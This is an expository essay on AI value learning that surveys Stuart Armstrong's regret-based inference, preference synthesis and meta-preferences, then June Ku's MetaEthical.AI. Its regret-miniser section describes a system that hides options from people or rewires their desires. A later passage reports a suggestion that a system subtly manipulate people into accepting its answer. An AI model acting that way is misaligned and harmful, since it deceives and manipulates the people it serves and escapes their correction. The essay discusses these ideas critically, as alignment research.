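So far the person has only talked, but suppose they can also act to raise or lower their chance of getting the sword. If they try to get it and then say they wanted it, Armstrong concludes that they are rational. They look anti-rational if they say this after trying to avoid it.

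There are now two decisions, getting presents and talking about them, and the person could still be a failed liar who is good at the first and hopeless at the second. But a planner that is rational about one thing and anti-rational about another takes longer to describe than one that is rational throughout, so a preference for simple explanations now counts against the failed liar. It counts more heavily after many rounds with different gifts, because any account on which the person is rational about some presents and anti-rational about others needs a list that grows with each new gift. If the person's actions keep matching their stated wishes, they are most likely rational. Armstrong offers this conclusion tentatively, writing "Victory?"

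When a person's actions and regrets disagree, regret can mark an action as a mistake without showing what kind of mistake it was. For example, a smoker buys a packet every morning and regrets it every evening. If regret shows that an action was bad for the person, then buying is bad for the smoker. A planner is a model of how someone turns values into actions, and the simplest single planner that fits the smoker is anti-rational, meaning it always does what they value least. On this account, the smoker buys cigarettes because they hate them, and expresses regret because they want to claim to be satisfied. The believable account is that the smoker speaks honestly and gives in to cravings, but this needs at least two rules, one for speech and one for buying. Observing the rest of the smoker's life would help, since they presumably also buy lunch and say they enjoyed it. But the simplest fix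 might then be a planner that always does the worst thing where cigarettes are concerned, which is still a poor theory of addiction.

### Polite people and people who regret everything

Armstrong calls the regret rule "kinda" correct. Someone who has just unwrapped a present from a beloved but formal relative may not say what they think of it, or may be talking about a different present. In the algebra, a large β represents politeness. If β + δ is above zero, a perfectly rational person who got the phone says "happy", however much they wanted the sword.

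People learn early to hide disappointment. *Prosocial lie-telling in preschoolers* reports that three-year-olds who received a disappointing gift lied to make the giver believe it was a good one. Smiles are not much more reliable as evidence than words. *Children's spontaneous emotional expressions while receiving (un)wanted prizes* reports that older children smile politely when they get a present, whether or not they like it. *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict* (2026) cites a finding that children tell more white lies to adults they know, and flatter people more when those people are present.

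Trusting regret except when the person is being polite requires an account of who gave the present, who is listening and what the local manners are. Armstrong acknowledges that this undoes much of the earlier progress. Once the rule depends on context in a complicated way, simplicity no longer distinguishes the honest person from the strange ones, unless somebody supplies the complicated description. He thinks the rule that stated regret is *often* correct is still somewhat useful.

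The regrets people report also depend on when they are asked. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) draws on research by the psychologists Gilovich and Medvec, who found that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. Participants in the study therefore reported at the end of each day whether they regretted a session on their phone. This is a sensible way to detect regret about an hour of scrolling, but it would probably miss regret about never calling a friend. An observer who collects regrets every evening could infer a different reward than one who asks after twenty years, and the regret rule does not determine which inference to believe.

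Another reader of Armstrong's post imagined a "hyperregret disorder", in which a person regrets every choice they make. Such a person complains about both the phone, which implies α ≥ 0, and the sword, which implies α ≤ 0. Together these give α = 0, so the rule implies they are indifferent between the gifts, though they may care a great deal. The objection is right, and it shows that the evidence comes from the difference between what someone regrets and what they don't. One could compare how strongly they regret each gift, but that requires assuming that stronger regret means a larger loss. Other things also affect how strongly people feel regret. Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues, in *What You See is What You Regret*, found that drawing people's attention to some of their past options made them regret their choice more.

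### The regret-minimiser

Armstrong also warns that a system built on this rule alone could become a "regret-minimiser". It could reduce complaints about phones by handing out swords, but also by keeping people with phones from learning that there were swords, or by changing people so that they stop wanting swords.

The longer version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* explains why a system might choose to change people. Suppose the system can replace what a person wants with some new desire, and thinks there is a small probability ε that the new desire would count as the person's real reward. The expected value of making the change is

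ε × (value by the new desire) + (1 − ε) × (value by the old one)

The system chooses the new desire, so it can choose one that is extremely easy to satisfy. If satisfying that desire does little harm by the old standard, the first term can outweigh the loss in the second even when ε is tiny. The system has a further incentive when people are not fully rational, because it can score higher by taking over their decisions than by letting them decide.

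The paper proposes detecting such an override by machine-learning regret, measured against the person's original reward. Someone rewired to love phones feels no human regret, but their machine-learning regret may be very large. The definition is useful, but applying it requires knowing the original reward, which the observer was using human regret to find.

Armstrong proposes balancing regret with other normative assumptions. In *Learning human preferences* he argues that nearly any judgement people make about preferences could serve as one, such as that shouting with a red face means anger, or that sudden changes in what someone wants tend to come with a personal crisis. Somebody has to add these assumptions explicitly. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021) suggests a shortcut: telling a system that already understands human concepts to treat a collection of psychology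 research as roughly true. That would add many assumptions at once, including any mistakes in the research.

### Labelling the lies

If context determines when regret is genuine, people may be able to describe those contexts. Armstrong suggests asking them whether regret that they or someone else expressed in a given situation was likely to be sincere, and assuming their answers are correct. With enough answers, one could train a system on a database of statements that people had labelled as lies, half-truths or honest remarks. Armstrong also mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body.

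The second post in the *Normative assumptions* series points out that the labels are human statements too. Someone who says "I am not racist" may be mistaken or lying, and the same is true when they add that the statement was true. Having other people do the labelling only uses one group's biases to judge another's. Armstrong asks whether we would be comfortable treating the output of such training as the *definition* of human values. He thinks it would be of some use but would probably fail hideously in unusual cases.

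Armstrong prefers to first choose the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves that seem important, then train the system to recognise those, and only then let it interpret people's answers. He admits that this still relies on humans answering questions, and argues that some ways of using their answers work better than others. His defence is partly fair, but the approach gives a great deal of influence to the people who choose the emotions. Answers also depend on who asks and how. In an earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong notes that an AI system could steer which meta-preferences people endorse by choosing which questions to ask. One way he suggests to limit this is to have the system work from data it cannot affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year.

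*Using lying to detect human values* (2018) proposes training a system to detect lies about facts, then running it on what people say about their values. Factual lies can be labelled without relying on testimony alone, because researchers can check facts such as whether money was in a drawer. The normative assumption is that lying about values resembles lying about facts. Armstrong finds this plausible because people have a model of their own values that feels factual to them, so misreporting it should produce the same hesitations and grimaces.

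A lie detector might well catch the nephew who praises the phone. But a reader pointed out that it would miss people who sincerely believe that they are kind or love animals and do not notice how often they act otherwise, because they are not lying.

### Why anchoring counts as a bias

People use regret, among other signs, to tell mistakes from values, and Armstrong wanted to identify the others. He used the anchoring bias as his example because almost everyone agrees that it is a mistake. His *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (2021) shows that little of this agreement can come from observing behaviour.

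Someone bids for chocolate in an auction where bidders do best by naming their true price. They value milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, but before each sale the announcer mentions the number 60 or 0, which raises or lowers their bid by €10. So they bid €50 or €30 for milk, and €40 or €20 for dark. A perfectly rational bidder would make the same bids if they got €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price close to a number they had just heard. A bidder with the anchoring bias who really prefers dark chocolate would also make them if the word "sweet" on the milk chocolate attracted them and the word "sour" on the dark put them off.

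A further experiment, in which the bidder chooses the number, seems to help. Someone who enjoys matching it might pick 0 for the pleasure of naming a low price, while someone who knows they have the bias would pick their own valuation to cancel it. But a defender of the rational bidder can always explain the result by adding another odd taste. Armstrong says this looks contrived only because we already assume a lot about people, for instance that they want money and are fairly good at keeping it. He is less hopeful here than in his 2017 post, since he now expects the "fully rational" account to look simpler, relative to its rivals, the more situations one considers.

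In 2017 he explained the agreement by saying that rationality is mostly a theory about what should not matter. Nobody thinks he is irrational for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. A diner who orders apple pie, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry seems irrational, because the cherry pie should not matter. Yet a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy is also influenced by a slice they don't take, and most people would call that good manners.

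The three versions of the anchoring experiment (the random number, the seller's private compliment or insult, and the same exchange in public) apply this idea. Armstrong judges that only the first is clearly a bias, and he attributes this judgment to the stories people tell about themselves. Those stories feature a few large emotions, such as shame and joy, and people tend to dismiss a small, isolated preference as a quirk they could easily lose. The insult involves pride, and the public version also involves reputation. The random-number version takes place in a calm room with nobody to impress, so people conclude that it involves no real preference and that the number must have caused an error.

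That is an argument by elimination, and it fails if the observer overlooks something the person cares about. For decades, economists and psychologists have given people one of two equally popular objects, offered to swap it for the other, and found that most refuse. They call this the endowment effect and usually class it as a bias, because owning a thing should not change how much a person likes it. *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect* (Baratgin, Godin and Jamet, 2022) argues that people refuse because they take the object as a present, and it is rude in France to exchange a present in front of the giver. Among the Kanak, the indigenous people of New Caledonia, a gift normally opens an exchange, so swapping is not rude.

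The researchers gave Kanak adults either a pen or a box of sweets. When a French experimenter ran the session in French, 49 of 60 people kept what they had. When a Kanak experimenter ran it in the local language, with the same objects in the same training centre, 30 of 60 did. The experimenter and the language changed together, so we can't tell which mattered. The researchers also inferred the role of manners from the pattern of choices. But an economist who assumed only a pen and sweets were at stake would have recorded a bias in the first session and none in the second.

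## Armstrong's synthesis of preferences and meta-preferences

An economist who knew that the French session involved manners as well as pens would still have to decide how much each mattered to the participants. In 2018 Armstrong posted a method for making such decisions. It combines everything a person values, including their views about their own preferences, into a single reward. In 2019 he rebuilt the method as a research agenda. By then he called the process synthesis, because he thinks people have no finished set of preferences to discover, so somebody has to construct one.

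Armstrong wanted a method that covered everything adequately, even if it was inelegant and had some arbitrary parts, which other people could improve later. Hedonic utilitarianism, the theory that only pleasure and pain matter, is elegant and covers every situation, but he thinks it ignores vast parts of what people value. Philosophers' papers on the trolley problem, which asks whether to kill one person to save several, are thorough but cover only a tiny part of morality.

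### Bacon against slimness

Armstrong's example is a person who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Each preference has a weight, on a scale from 0 to 100, for how strongly the person holds it. Let B be 1 if the person always eats bacon when they feel like it and 0 if they never do, and let S be the reverse. If liking bacon has weight 6 and staying slim has weight 5, the combined reward is

6B + 5S

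Always eating bacon scores 6, which is higher than the 5 for never eating it. A compromise may score higher than both. If eating bacon only on Sundays gave the person 0.6 of each reward, it would score (0.6 × 6) + (0.6 × 5) = 6.6.

The model also includes endorsements, which are numbers from −1 to 1 that measure how far one preference involves approval or disapproval of a reward or of another preference. A reader asked why this needed a separate number when a weight could be negative. Armstrong answered by comparing "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". Someone with the third preference doesn't want to be fat; they want slimness to stop mattering to them. So in the model, disapproval can reduce a preference's or reward's weight to zero but not below.

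Suppose the person also thinks that short-term wants should count less. This meta-preference has weight 4 and an endorsement of −1 for liking bacon, so a simple calculation subtracts 4 from 6 and leaves 2. The person may also have opinions about the meta-preference, and those opinions may be circular. For example, the smoker feels guilty in the evening and dismisses that guilt in the morning, and each judgement reduces the weight of the other. The result then depends on which judgement an observer applies first.

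Armstrong's solution is to try every order. He lines up the preferences, goes through them one at a time, and adjusts each by the endorsements of those that came before it, never letting a weight fall below zero:

W(v) = max(0, w(v) + Σ e(u, v) · W(u))

Here w(v) is the original weight of preference v, e(u, v) is u's endorsement of v, and the sum covers every preference u earlier in the order, with its weight already adjusted. Armstrong then repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

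The three preferences in the example have six possible orders. In three of them, the meta-preference comes before bacon and reduces bacon's weight to 6 − 4 = 2. In the other three, it comes too late to have any effect, and bacon's weight stays at 6. The average is 4. Slimness has weight 5 in every order, so it now outweighs bacon. But the meta-preference has only half its full effect, lowering bacon's weight by 2 instead of 4.

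By the same arithmetic, a single meta-preference can never remove more than half the weight of the preference it opposes, however strongly the person holds it. If the meta-preference about bacon had a weight of 100, bacon would still get 0 in half the orders and 6 in the rest, for an average of 3. Frankfurt's unwilling addict might have a craving of weight 12 and a desire to abstain of weight 5. Even if he rejected the craving completely, it would keep a weight of 6, so under the model he would on balance want the drug.

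The method produces an answer for the smoker that doesn't depend on which judgement they felt most recently. Suppose the morning judgement has weight 6, the evening judgement has weight 4, and each completely rejects the other. The adjusted weights for morning and evening are 6 and 0 when the morning judgement comes first, and 2 and 4 when the evening judgement does. The averages are 4 for the morning and 2 for the evening. This ends the regress, but only because Armstrong chose a procedure that has to end. One reader suggested an endless series of levels of endorsement instead. Armstrong told readers who disliked mathematics to skip this part of the post, since there was "no real insight here".

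### Which version of the person to ask

People have no opinion about most things until somebody asks. Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction, which would let them eat bacon and be slim. They will be against it if the first description they hear begins "lazy people can cheat by...", and in favour if it begins "efficient people can optimise by...".

The 2018 model handles this by predicting what the person would come to think. For each possible future, it averages the weights the person would give the preference on each day, counting each day slightly less than the one before. With Armstrong's suggested discount factor of 0.999 a day, an opinion held a thousand days from now counts about 37% as much as one held today. The model then averages over the futures in which the person forms an opinion without an AI system steering them. Armstrong admitted that he had not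 defined those futures, and called this a critical problem.

Predicting a person's future opinions also corrects some mistakes. People often want to be slim because they expect it to make them happier or healthier. If someone would feel no better after slimming down, the model would predict a low weight for slimness and a high weight for happiness, correcting the mistake before the person made it.

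But in another of Armstrong's examples, the person finds dieting unpleasant, gives up, and adopts a story about accepting their own foibles. The predicted weight of slimness is low here too, and he treats this as another case of predictable moral change, though this change is harder to see as an improvement. Similarly, if a smoker will probably fail to quit and make peace with that, the synthesis would discount their current wish to quit in advance.

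In the 2019 agenda, Armstrong drops these predictions and tries to capture a person's preferences at, or close to, one moment. He explains why in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). "There is a future Stuart who is probably a Nazi", he says, because enough pressure could turn him into one, and other future Stuarts are saints. Choosing which to listen to requires a criterion, and at least part of it has to come from the present Stuart.

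Armstrong also worries that a series of reasonable improvements can end somewhere terrible. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate, becomes so, and then wants to be more compassionate still. Eventually he values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally he removes the humans because they damage mountains. Each version approves of the next. He argues that the only protection is to keep checking the later versions against what the first one meant by compassion.

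For the same reason, he does not aim for reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences all agree. Someone with hardly any preferences can reach it easily. Armstrong thinks the risk of losing something valuable on the way far outweighs the benefit of consistency.

The change also removes an oddity in the 2018 model. If a preference is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0 or 10, that model gives it 5, so the AI system pursues a compromise that the person won't hold in either future. But people also want to go on learning what matters, and a system that works from today's preferences makes this harder. Armstrong lists continued moral growth among the things his agenda does not fully capture. He told the Future of Life Institute that one could average a person's present preferences with their reasonable future ones, provided that "reasonable" could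 be defined.

### Partial preferences

The agenda aims to construct a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. Armstrong does not think people already have one, but he wants to build one because preferences without this structure tend to drift. Someone might swap a chocolate mousse for cherry pie, and the cherry pie for maple pie, and then notice that they prefer the mousse to the maple pie. Which dessert they end up with depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong would rather settle such conflicts deliberately than leave them to chance, especially if people later gain the power to edit their own minds.

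Armstrong's synthesis starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons inside a person's mental model that vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. For example, someone going to the cinema may prefer to go with a friend. Their mental model contains the film, themselves, and the friend, who is either there or not. Nearly everything else in the universe could be different without changing the comparison.

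*Partial preferences and models* gives a formal definition. It divides the description of a world into foreground variables, which the person is comparing, and background variables, which they are not considering at the moment. Call two settings of the foreground a and b. The person has a partial preference for a over b if, in their model,

(a, z) is better than (b, z) for every background z

Taken literally, "every background" includes those in which the cinema is on fire, and nobody would want their friend to join them there. The person has not made a mistake, because they were not thinking about fires. So a partial preference is reliable only in roughly the situations the person had in mind, and somebody has to work out how far to extend it.

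This definition lets Armstrong get around his own result with Mindermann, which showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's reward. Mental models are part of how the brain produces behaviour, so two people who act identically can have different ones. He still needs a normative assumption, namely that the judgements in these models count as preferences. He acknowledges that this is a choice and that nothing compels anyone to make it.

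An observer also has to find out what the parts of a mental model refer to, which was the difficulty with Alice's poker hand. Armstrong proposes labelling the parts and testing the labels by how well they predict behaviour. If a researcher labels a pattern of brain activity "hunger", but it appears only when the person is having sex, the label is bad at predicting when the person will eat, and the researcher should change it. Armstrong expects better neuroscience to help, but until then he would use indirect evidence, such as what people say about themselves when they have no reason to lie.

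### One-step hypotheticals

At any moment, a person is thinking about very few of their preferences. Armstrong notes in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that while writing he is trying to explain his ideas, not thinking about his political beliefs or taste in music. He could bring those to mind immediately if someone asked.

A one-step hypothetical is a prompt that gets a person to imagine a situation and judge it. It might be a friend's question, an email, or something on television in the background, and the person doesn't have to reply. The prompt has to be brief and the first one in the period the observer is interested in, such as a week, so that it changes the person as little as possible. It can still be about something new to them, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Nobody could ask a real person all these questions, so an AI system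 would have to estimate most of the reactions.

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone how much they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5 but vary a lot. They depend on the time of day and on whether the question mentions, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. One could take the average, or decide that the person is most truly themselves in the evening, or that their liking for handmade things is a passing reaction to a pleasant word. The person's meta-preferences would help to choose among these interpretations.

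In reality, an observer could ask only one or two of these questions before the person's attitude to the violin started to change. Armstrong suggests learning from other purchases how the time of day and the wording affect this person's answers, and using that to correct the answer about the violin. This assumes that people don't have a separate set of quirks for every object, which seems reasonable.

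A reader questioned why later answers should be considered tainted, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. This is a serious objection to a method meant to find mistakes. Using only first reactions protects people from being talked into things, but people often feel regret only after thinking again. For example, when a smoker is offered a cigarette, their first reaction may be the one they would most like an observer to ignore.

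Another reader asked whether the hypotheticals reveal preferences that were already there or force people to make something up, and Armstrong replied that it was "a bit of both". In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, he also acknowledges that a person may want apples today and wrongly believe they will want apples tomorrow, when they will actually want oranges. Asking them today gives the wrong answer about tomorrow, and he calls this a strong argument for assessing preferences over time rather than at a single moment. That argument conflicts with his reasons for relying on the present self, and the agenda only partly resolves the conflict by allowing a short period around the chosen moment.

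Meta-preferences can make a person's values depend on what they could be persuaded of. *Conditional meta preferences* points out that many people would want to believe a philosophical position if someone gave them a very convincing argument for it. An observer who took this at face value would have to consider what the person would believe after hearing any argument, however long. The agenda therefore includes conditional meta-preferences only if their conditions can be met with a small amount of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person.

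### Combining the pieces

Next, the system has to group similar partial preferences and extend them to new situations. Somebody who avoids an alley because they might get mugged probably fears violence and theft elsewhere too. Armstrong thought that standard machine learning could do much of this. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on the philosophical problems of AI safety, disagreed. Dai values the existence of positive conscious experiences but cannot tell which physical systems have them. He did not see how machine learning could extend this preference to new cases when philosophers can't. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, but he argued that the problem belonged to the earlier task of working out what a person's concepts refer to, though it is no easier to solve there.

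The extended preferences then need a common scale. In 2019, Armstrong chose to set each preference's best possible outcome at 1 and its average outcome at 0, then multiply by how strongly the person holds the preference. He had previously used the gap between the most a person could do to satisfy a preference and the most they could do to damage it. A reader pointed out that two people with identical values but different abilities would then get different results. Armstrong says he has found no scale with all the properties one would want, and that several seem acceptable.

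By default, the method adds together preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. For preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, it uses a more cautious rule, a smoothed version of the minimum, because Armstrong thinks these preferences are easier to lose. Suppose someone wants to be both honest and kind. A life that scores 9 for honesty and 1 for kindness has the same total as one that scores 5 for both, but its minimum is 1 rather than 5, so the method ranks the second life higher.

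Simple addition is also vulnerable to errors. One reader asked Armstrong to imagine a thousand weak preferences, one of which is misdefined so that its value reaches a million if the world is full of paperclips. The system would make paperclips, and the other 999 preferences would hardly matter. Armstrong agreed and said a softened minimum was better than a sum for this purpose.

Meta-preferences now raise or lower the weights. The agenda replaces the 2018 model's averaging with a fixed ranking, in which each meta-preference can affect only those below it. This prevents circular influence and lets a meta-preference have its full effect. But preferences that refer to themselves, or to each other in a loop, don't fit in the ranking, and Armstrong leaves them as an unsolved problem. They include the preferences of the morning and evening smoker, which the older model could handle.

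Armstrong weighs meta-preferences against other preferences, so a meta-preference does not prevail just because it ranks higher. In his example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. In effect he accepts Watson's complaint that a desire about desires is just one more competing desire. But he has to express each weight as a single number, which mostly erases Smith's distinction between being sure that something matters and thinking that it matters a great deal.

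People may also have opinions about the synthesis itself. A philosopher might want higher-order preferences to count for more, or simple preferences to count for more than complicated ones. Armstrong would combine these opinions using the standard method, even if the person thinks that method is wrong, and then use the result to change how the method treats everything else. If the opinions also affected how they themselves were combined, the process might never finish, or a preference might strengthen itself. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so a rule favouring simplicity would increase its own weight.

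A person can change many of the rules, but Armstrong stops the regress by writing the rule for handling those changes himself. He acknowledges this and says that designers should know when they are overriding someone's views with their own. He hopes that reasonable variations in the rules would all lead to acceptable results. He told the Future of Life Institute that if a small change led to disaster, something would be wrong with the whole approach.

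Armstrong worked through an invented case in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. Its preference for putting a cube in the right bin over the wrong one has weight 20, and the same preference for eggs has weight 17. It also has a meta-preference, with weight 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. This moves the weights closer together, to 19 and 18. A meta-preference of weight 1.5 would have made both weights 18.5.

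The robot also dislikes seeing objects move along the conveyor belt, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The method therefore gives these two situations the same average value, so it ranks an egg at the start of the belt above an egg on the floor, which makes no sense. Another meta-preference, that only preferences involving the bins should matter, then deletes everything about the belt. This removes the error, but only because Armstrong gave the robot a meta-preference that happened to do so. Real people may have no meta-preference that removes the errors a synthesis introduces.

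### False beliefs and cruelty

Armstrong wants the synthesis to correct a person's factual errors. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly think it would make them happy and respected. The system would record that they want happiness and respect, and steer them away from the relationship. Similarly, "trees can think, so we should protect them" would become "if trees could think, we should protect them".

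Armstrong's synthesis would not correct cruelty. If a person is selfish or bigoted, and this does not rest on a factual mistake, their utility function will be too, because, he argues, the synthesis is supposed to represent that particular person. The system can correct someone who wants to date the wrong person because the relationship would frustrate another of their own goals. A cruel person may have no goal that their cruelty frustrates, so the system would need somebody else's standard to remove it. Armstrong would deal with cruelty later, when combining different people's utility functions, and has suggested removing the wish to harm others at that point. Even then, he finds the boundary unclear, since part of the fun of winning at chess is that the other player loses.

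The line between facts and values is also less clear than the dating example suggests. In the 2018 post, Armstrong describes someone who thinks eating pigs is fine because pigs have no souls, and liposuction is wrong because it defiles a body that has one. If there are no souls, this person could decide that what matters is the capacity to think and suffer, and stop eating pigs. They could decide that "defilement" means nothing, and accept liposuction. Or they could keep both opinions and justify them by tradition, which Armstrong says often happens. Correcting the belief does not determine which of these positions the person should hold. The 2018 model would have predicted which one they would choose, but the 2019 version has less information for predicting this because it relies on their first reactions.

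### People with terrible meta-preferences

Wei Dai's main objection was that the scheme gives people's meta-preferences too much control over the outcome. He said he would worry less if Armstrong applied it to someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. But many people's meta-preferences seem terrible, and people with different meta-preferences would end up with different values, which can't all be right if there are moral facts. Locking in these results before anyone had worked out how to do philosophy properly could be a disaster. He thought preventing this might require "metaphilosophical paternalism", in which someone corrects how other people reason about values.

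Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to a person's preferences and less to their meta-preferences. This would help Huckleberry Finn, whose sympathy for Jim was better than his conscience, but it would harm a man who is ashamed of his violent temper, because his meta-preference is the decent part of him. The adjustment works only if someone has already judged whose meta-preferences are terrible, and the scheme was supposed to avoid relying on an outsider's judgement.

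Wei Dai also argued that the scheme might be hard to apply even to MacAskill. MacAskill tries to discover his values by doing philosophy, so a system that followed his meta-preferences would need to learn to do philosophy too. Armstrong answered that the system would more likely produce a result that MacAskill would find untidy and ad hoc, though he could understand the reasons for it. Armstrong considers that adequate, but whether he is right depends on whether a better answer exists. He doubts that there are moral facts in Wei Dai's sense, while Wei Dai is uncertain, so they disagree about how much could be lost by accepting an untidy answer.

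Charlie Steiner, who was working on similar problems, liked the agenda more than most proposals of its kind but thought Armstrong had designed too much of it by hand. He compared it with the history of image recognition, where researchers spent years writing rules for what to look for in a picture and eventually did much better with large models that learned their own patterns. Steiner suspected the same would happen here, and that nobody yet knew enough about learning values to plan in detail.

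When the interviewer from the Future of Life Institute raised the same comparison, Armstrong replied that image recognition researchers know what success looks like and can check whether the computer has found the cat. Nobody has a list of correct human values to check a synthesis against, so more data can't show whether the method oversimplifies, and the designer has to rule out the worst possibilities in advance. This is a good reply to the claim that large models would make normative assumptions unnecessary. It doesn't show that Armstrong's categories are the right ones, and he said he expected experiments to change them.

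Steiner's other criticism is more about meta-preferences. The agenda collects many quick judgements, each made independently, and relies on some of them to sort out the rest. Steiner thought this would work well if people were reliable about how to combine their preferences, but he believed they often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if anyone acted on them. Adding more steps of this kind made him trust such a system less. Armstrong's partial defence is that a meta-preference's effect is limited by its weight, but people can hold a bad principle very strongly, as Bennett's example of Himmler shows.

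### Refusing the answer

Armstrong's biggest worry is that people would reject the result. If a machine told people what they really prefer, many would reject the answer on principle, whatever it was. He compares this to a logical paradox, because the best synthesis for such a person is always one that the machine did not perform. He considers this reluctance a perfectly acceptable meta-preference that everyone has to some degree, but says he has no way to include it in the synthesis.

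In 2018 Armstrong considered measuring how strongly a person would object to each possible answer about their values. If they would object equally to every answer, the objection doesn't help to choose between answers, and the system can ignore it. If they would object more to some answers than to others, the system can try to reduce the objection. This is sensible, but an observer would have to distinguish someone who resents being told what they value from someone who has noticed a mistake, when both would say that the answer was wrong.

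Armstrong also suggests that the system could propose a first version and then revise it with the person, which might make them more willing to accept it. He adds that if the designers were confident the result was safe, they might want the system to subtly manipulate the person into agreeing with it. A reader asked why the system should not let people change the answer and learn from the consequences, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less and rebel more.

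The reader's suggestion fits the project better. If the system may change a person's judgements when they go against it, those judgements no longer provide a check. Armstrong's warning about the regret-minimiser also applies here.

### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

In 2019 Armstrong gave his agenda about a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI system, and a 95% chance of producing ideas useful for other approaches. He presented it as version 0.9 and asked for criticism. He followed it with the sorting robot example a few months later, but he had invented both the robot and its preferences.

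His posts do not report a trial of the full method on a person. The closest is a light-hearted post from January 2020, in which he ranked the Star Wars films and examined how he had done it. He was sure from the start that *The Empire Strikes Back* was good and *The Phantom Menace* was terrible. He compared the others by whatever came to mind, such as characters or endings, then adjusted the list to remove any circular preferences. He thought his order would have been substantially different on another day, which he took as evidence that such rankings are constructed rather than discovered.

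The exercise also made Armstrong less sure about meta-preferences. He had ranked *The Rise of Skywalker* lower than he might have because he would be publishing the list and did not think he could defend a higher place. He wasn't sure whether wanting a defensible ranking was a preference about his preferences or just an ordinary wish to look sensible. If the category was unclear, he wrote, that part of the agenda needed work. It is a small example, but Armstrong invented the scheme and was judging something he knew well, so other people would probably find the distinction at least as hard to draw.

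By 2022 he had moved from Oxford to the company Aligned AI and was working on a different part of the problem. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview from that year, he describes what happens when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting the world. If a system learns to recognise happy people from pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, it could be learning about faces or about words. When it is shown a smiling face labelled "sad", it has to work out that its goal could mean either. Aligned AI published a test in which a system has to notice this kind of ambiguity and propose the possible meanings.

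This project was narrower, but it dealt with what Armstrong had already called the hardest part of the agenda. In 2019 he thought that contradictory, changeable and manipulable preferences were relatively manageable. The harder problem was that people have no preferences about situations unlike any they have considered. His example was a species of humans bred to want to be slaves, although they did not enjoy it. Most people would not know what to think about this, because their objections to slavery assume that the slaves are unwilling. Better ways of combining a person's existing preferences do not help if none of those preferences covers the case.

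Armstrong argues that people have sometimes extended their values successfully. The Americans who declared that all men are created equal did not have votes for women in mind, but he sees a fairly direct connection between the two. He doesn't think the original idea already contained the right extension. In his view, human values have no true essence, so researchers can't tell from theory alone whether such extensions will succeed and have to try them.

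*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the goal of a single utility function, arguing that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values and that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values have no common scale. Armstrong partly agrees. He told AXRP that most people have no defined answer to how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. But he thinks a system can manage without one, because nearly all the answers people might give would lead to a world that contains both art and living humans. This defence is reasonable where a compromise is available, but it is less helpful when someone has to either buy the cigarettes or not.

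Meta-preferences still had a role in the new project, but Armstrong no longer had a settled procedure for them. He said a system could extend a person's everyday values to new situations and then fit the results to their meta-preferences, or it could extend the meta-preferences first and fit the everyday values to those. He added that nobody really knew which would work better.

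## MetaEthical.AI: extrapolating values by the brain's own criteria

Armstrong stopped the regress by writing the last rule of his synthesis himself. June Ku wanted that rule to come from the person too. Ku's proposal, MetaEthical.AI, is for an AI system to find, in a person's brain, the standards they use to decide what to value. The system then works out what they would value if they applied those standards better.

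Ku introduced the proposal in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019). Metaethics is the study of what makes moral claims true, and metasemantics is the study of what determines what a thought is about. Ku thinks any attempt to write down human values directly will leave something out, and that defining how to find them is more promising. Ku summarizes the proposal as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run, and MetaEthical.AI similarly defines the right answer without giving a practical way to compute it. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it.

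Even with these enormous assumptions, the problem isn't trivial, because somebody still has to interpret the brain's activity, as with the scan of the smoker.

### From neurons to decisions

The system first translates the brain's physical activity into a decision algorithm, a description in terms of beliefs, desires and choices. Ku's outline of the method, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), sets several conditions on the translation. The first is that it must match the brain's causal structure. Write b for a state of the brain, t(b) for the state that follows it physically, f for the translation, and d for one step of the decision algorithm. Then, for every state the brain could be in,

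f(t(b)) = d(f(b))

On the left, the brain runs for a moment and the observer translates the result, while on the right, the observer translates first and then runs the algorithm. Suppose a thirsty person's brain state translates as "wants water and believes there is some in the fridge", and the algorithm's next step is a decision to open the fridge. The brain's next state must then translate as the same decision. The two sides must also agree in situations that never arise, such as one in which the person knows the fridge is empty.

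This is stricter than fitting behaviour. It could separate the two Alices at the poker table, who make the same call by different calculations. Many contrived translations would still pass, so Ku adds further conditions. The algorithm should compress the brain's workings, giving a much shorter description than a list of everything the neurons do. It should be charitable, portraying the person as having coherent beliefs (someone who thinks rain is 70% likely shouldn't also think a dry day is 50% likely) and making choices that serve their desires. It should also be ambitious, explaining as much as possible as part of the person's decision-making.

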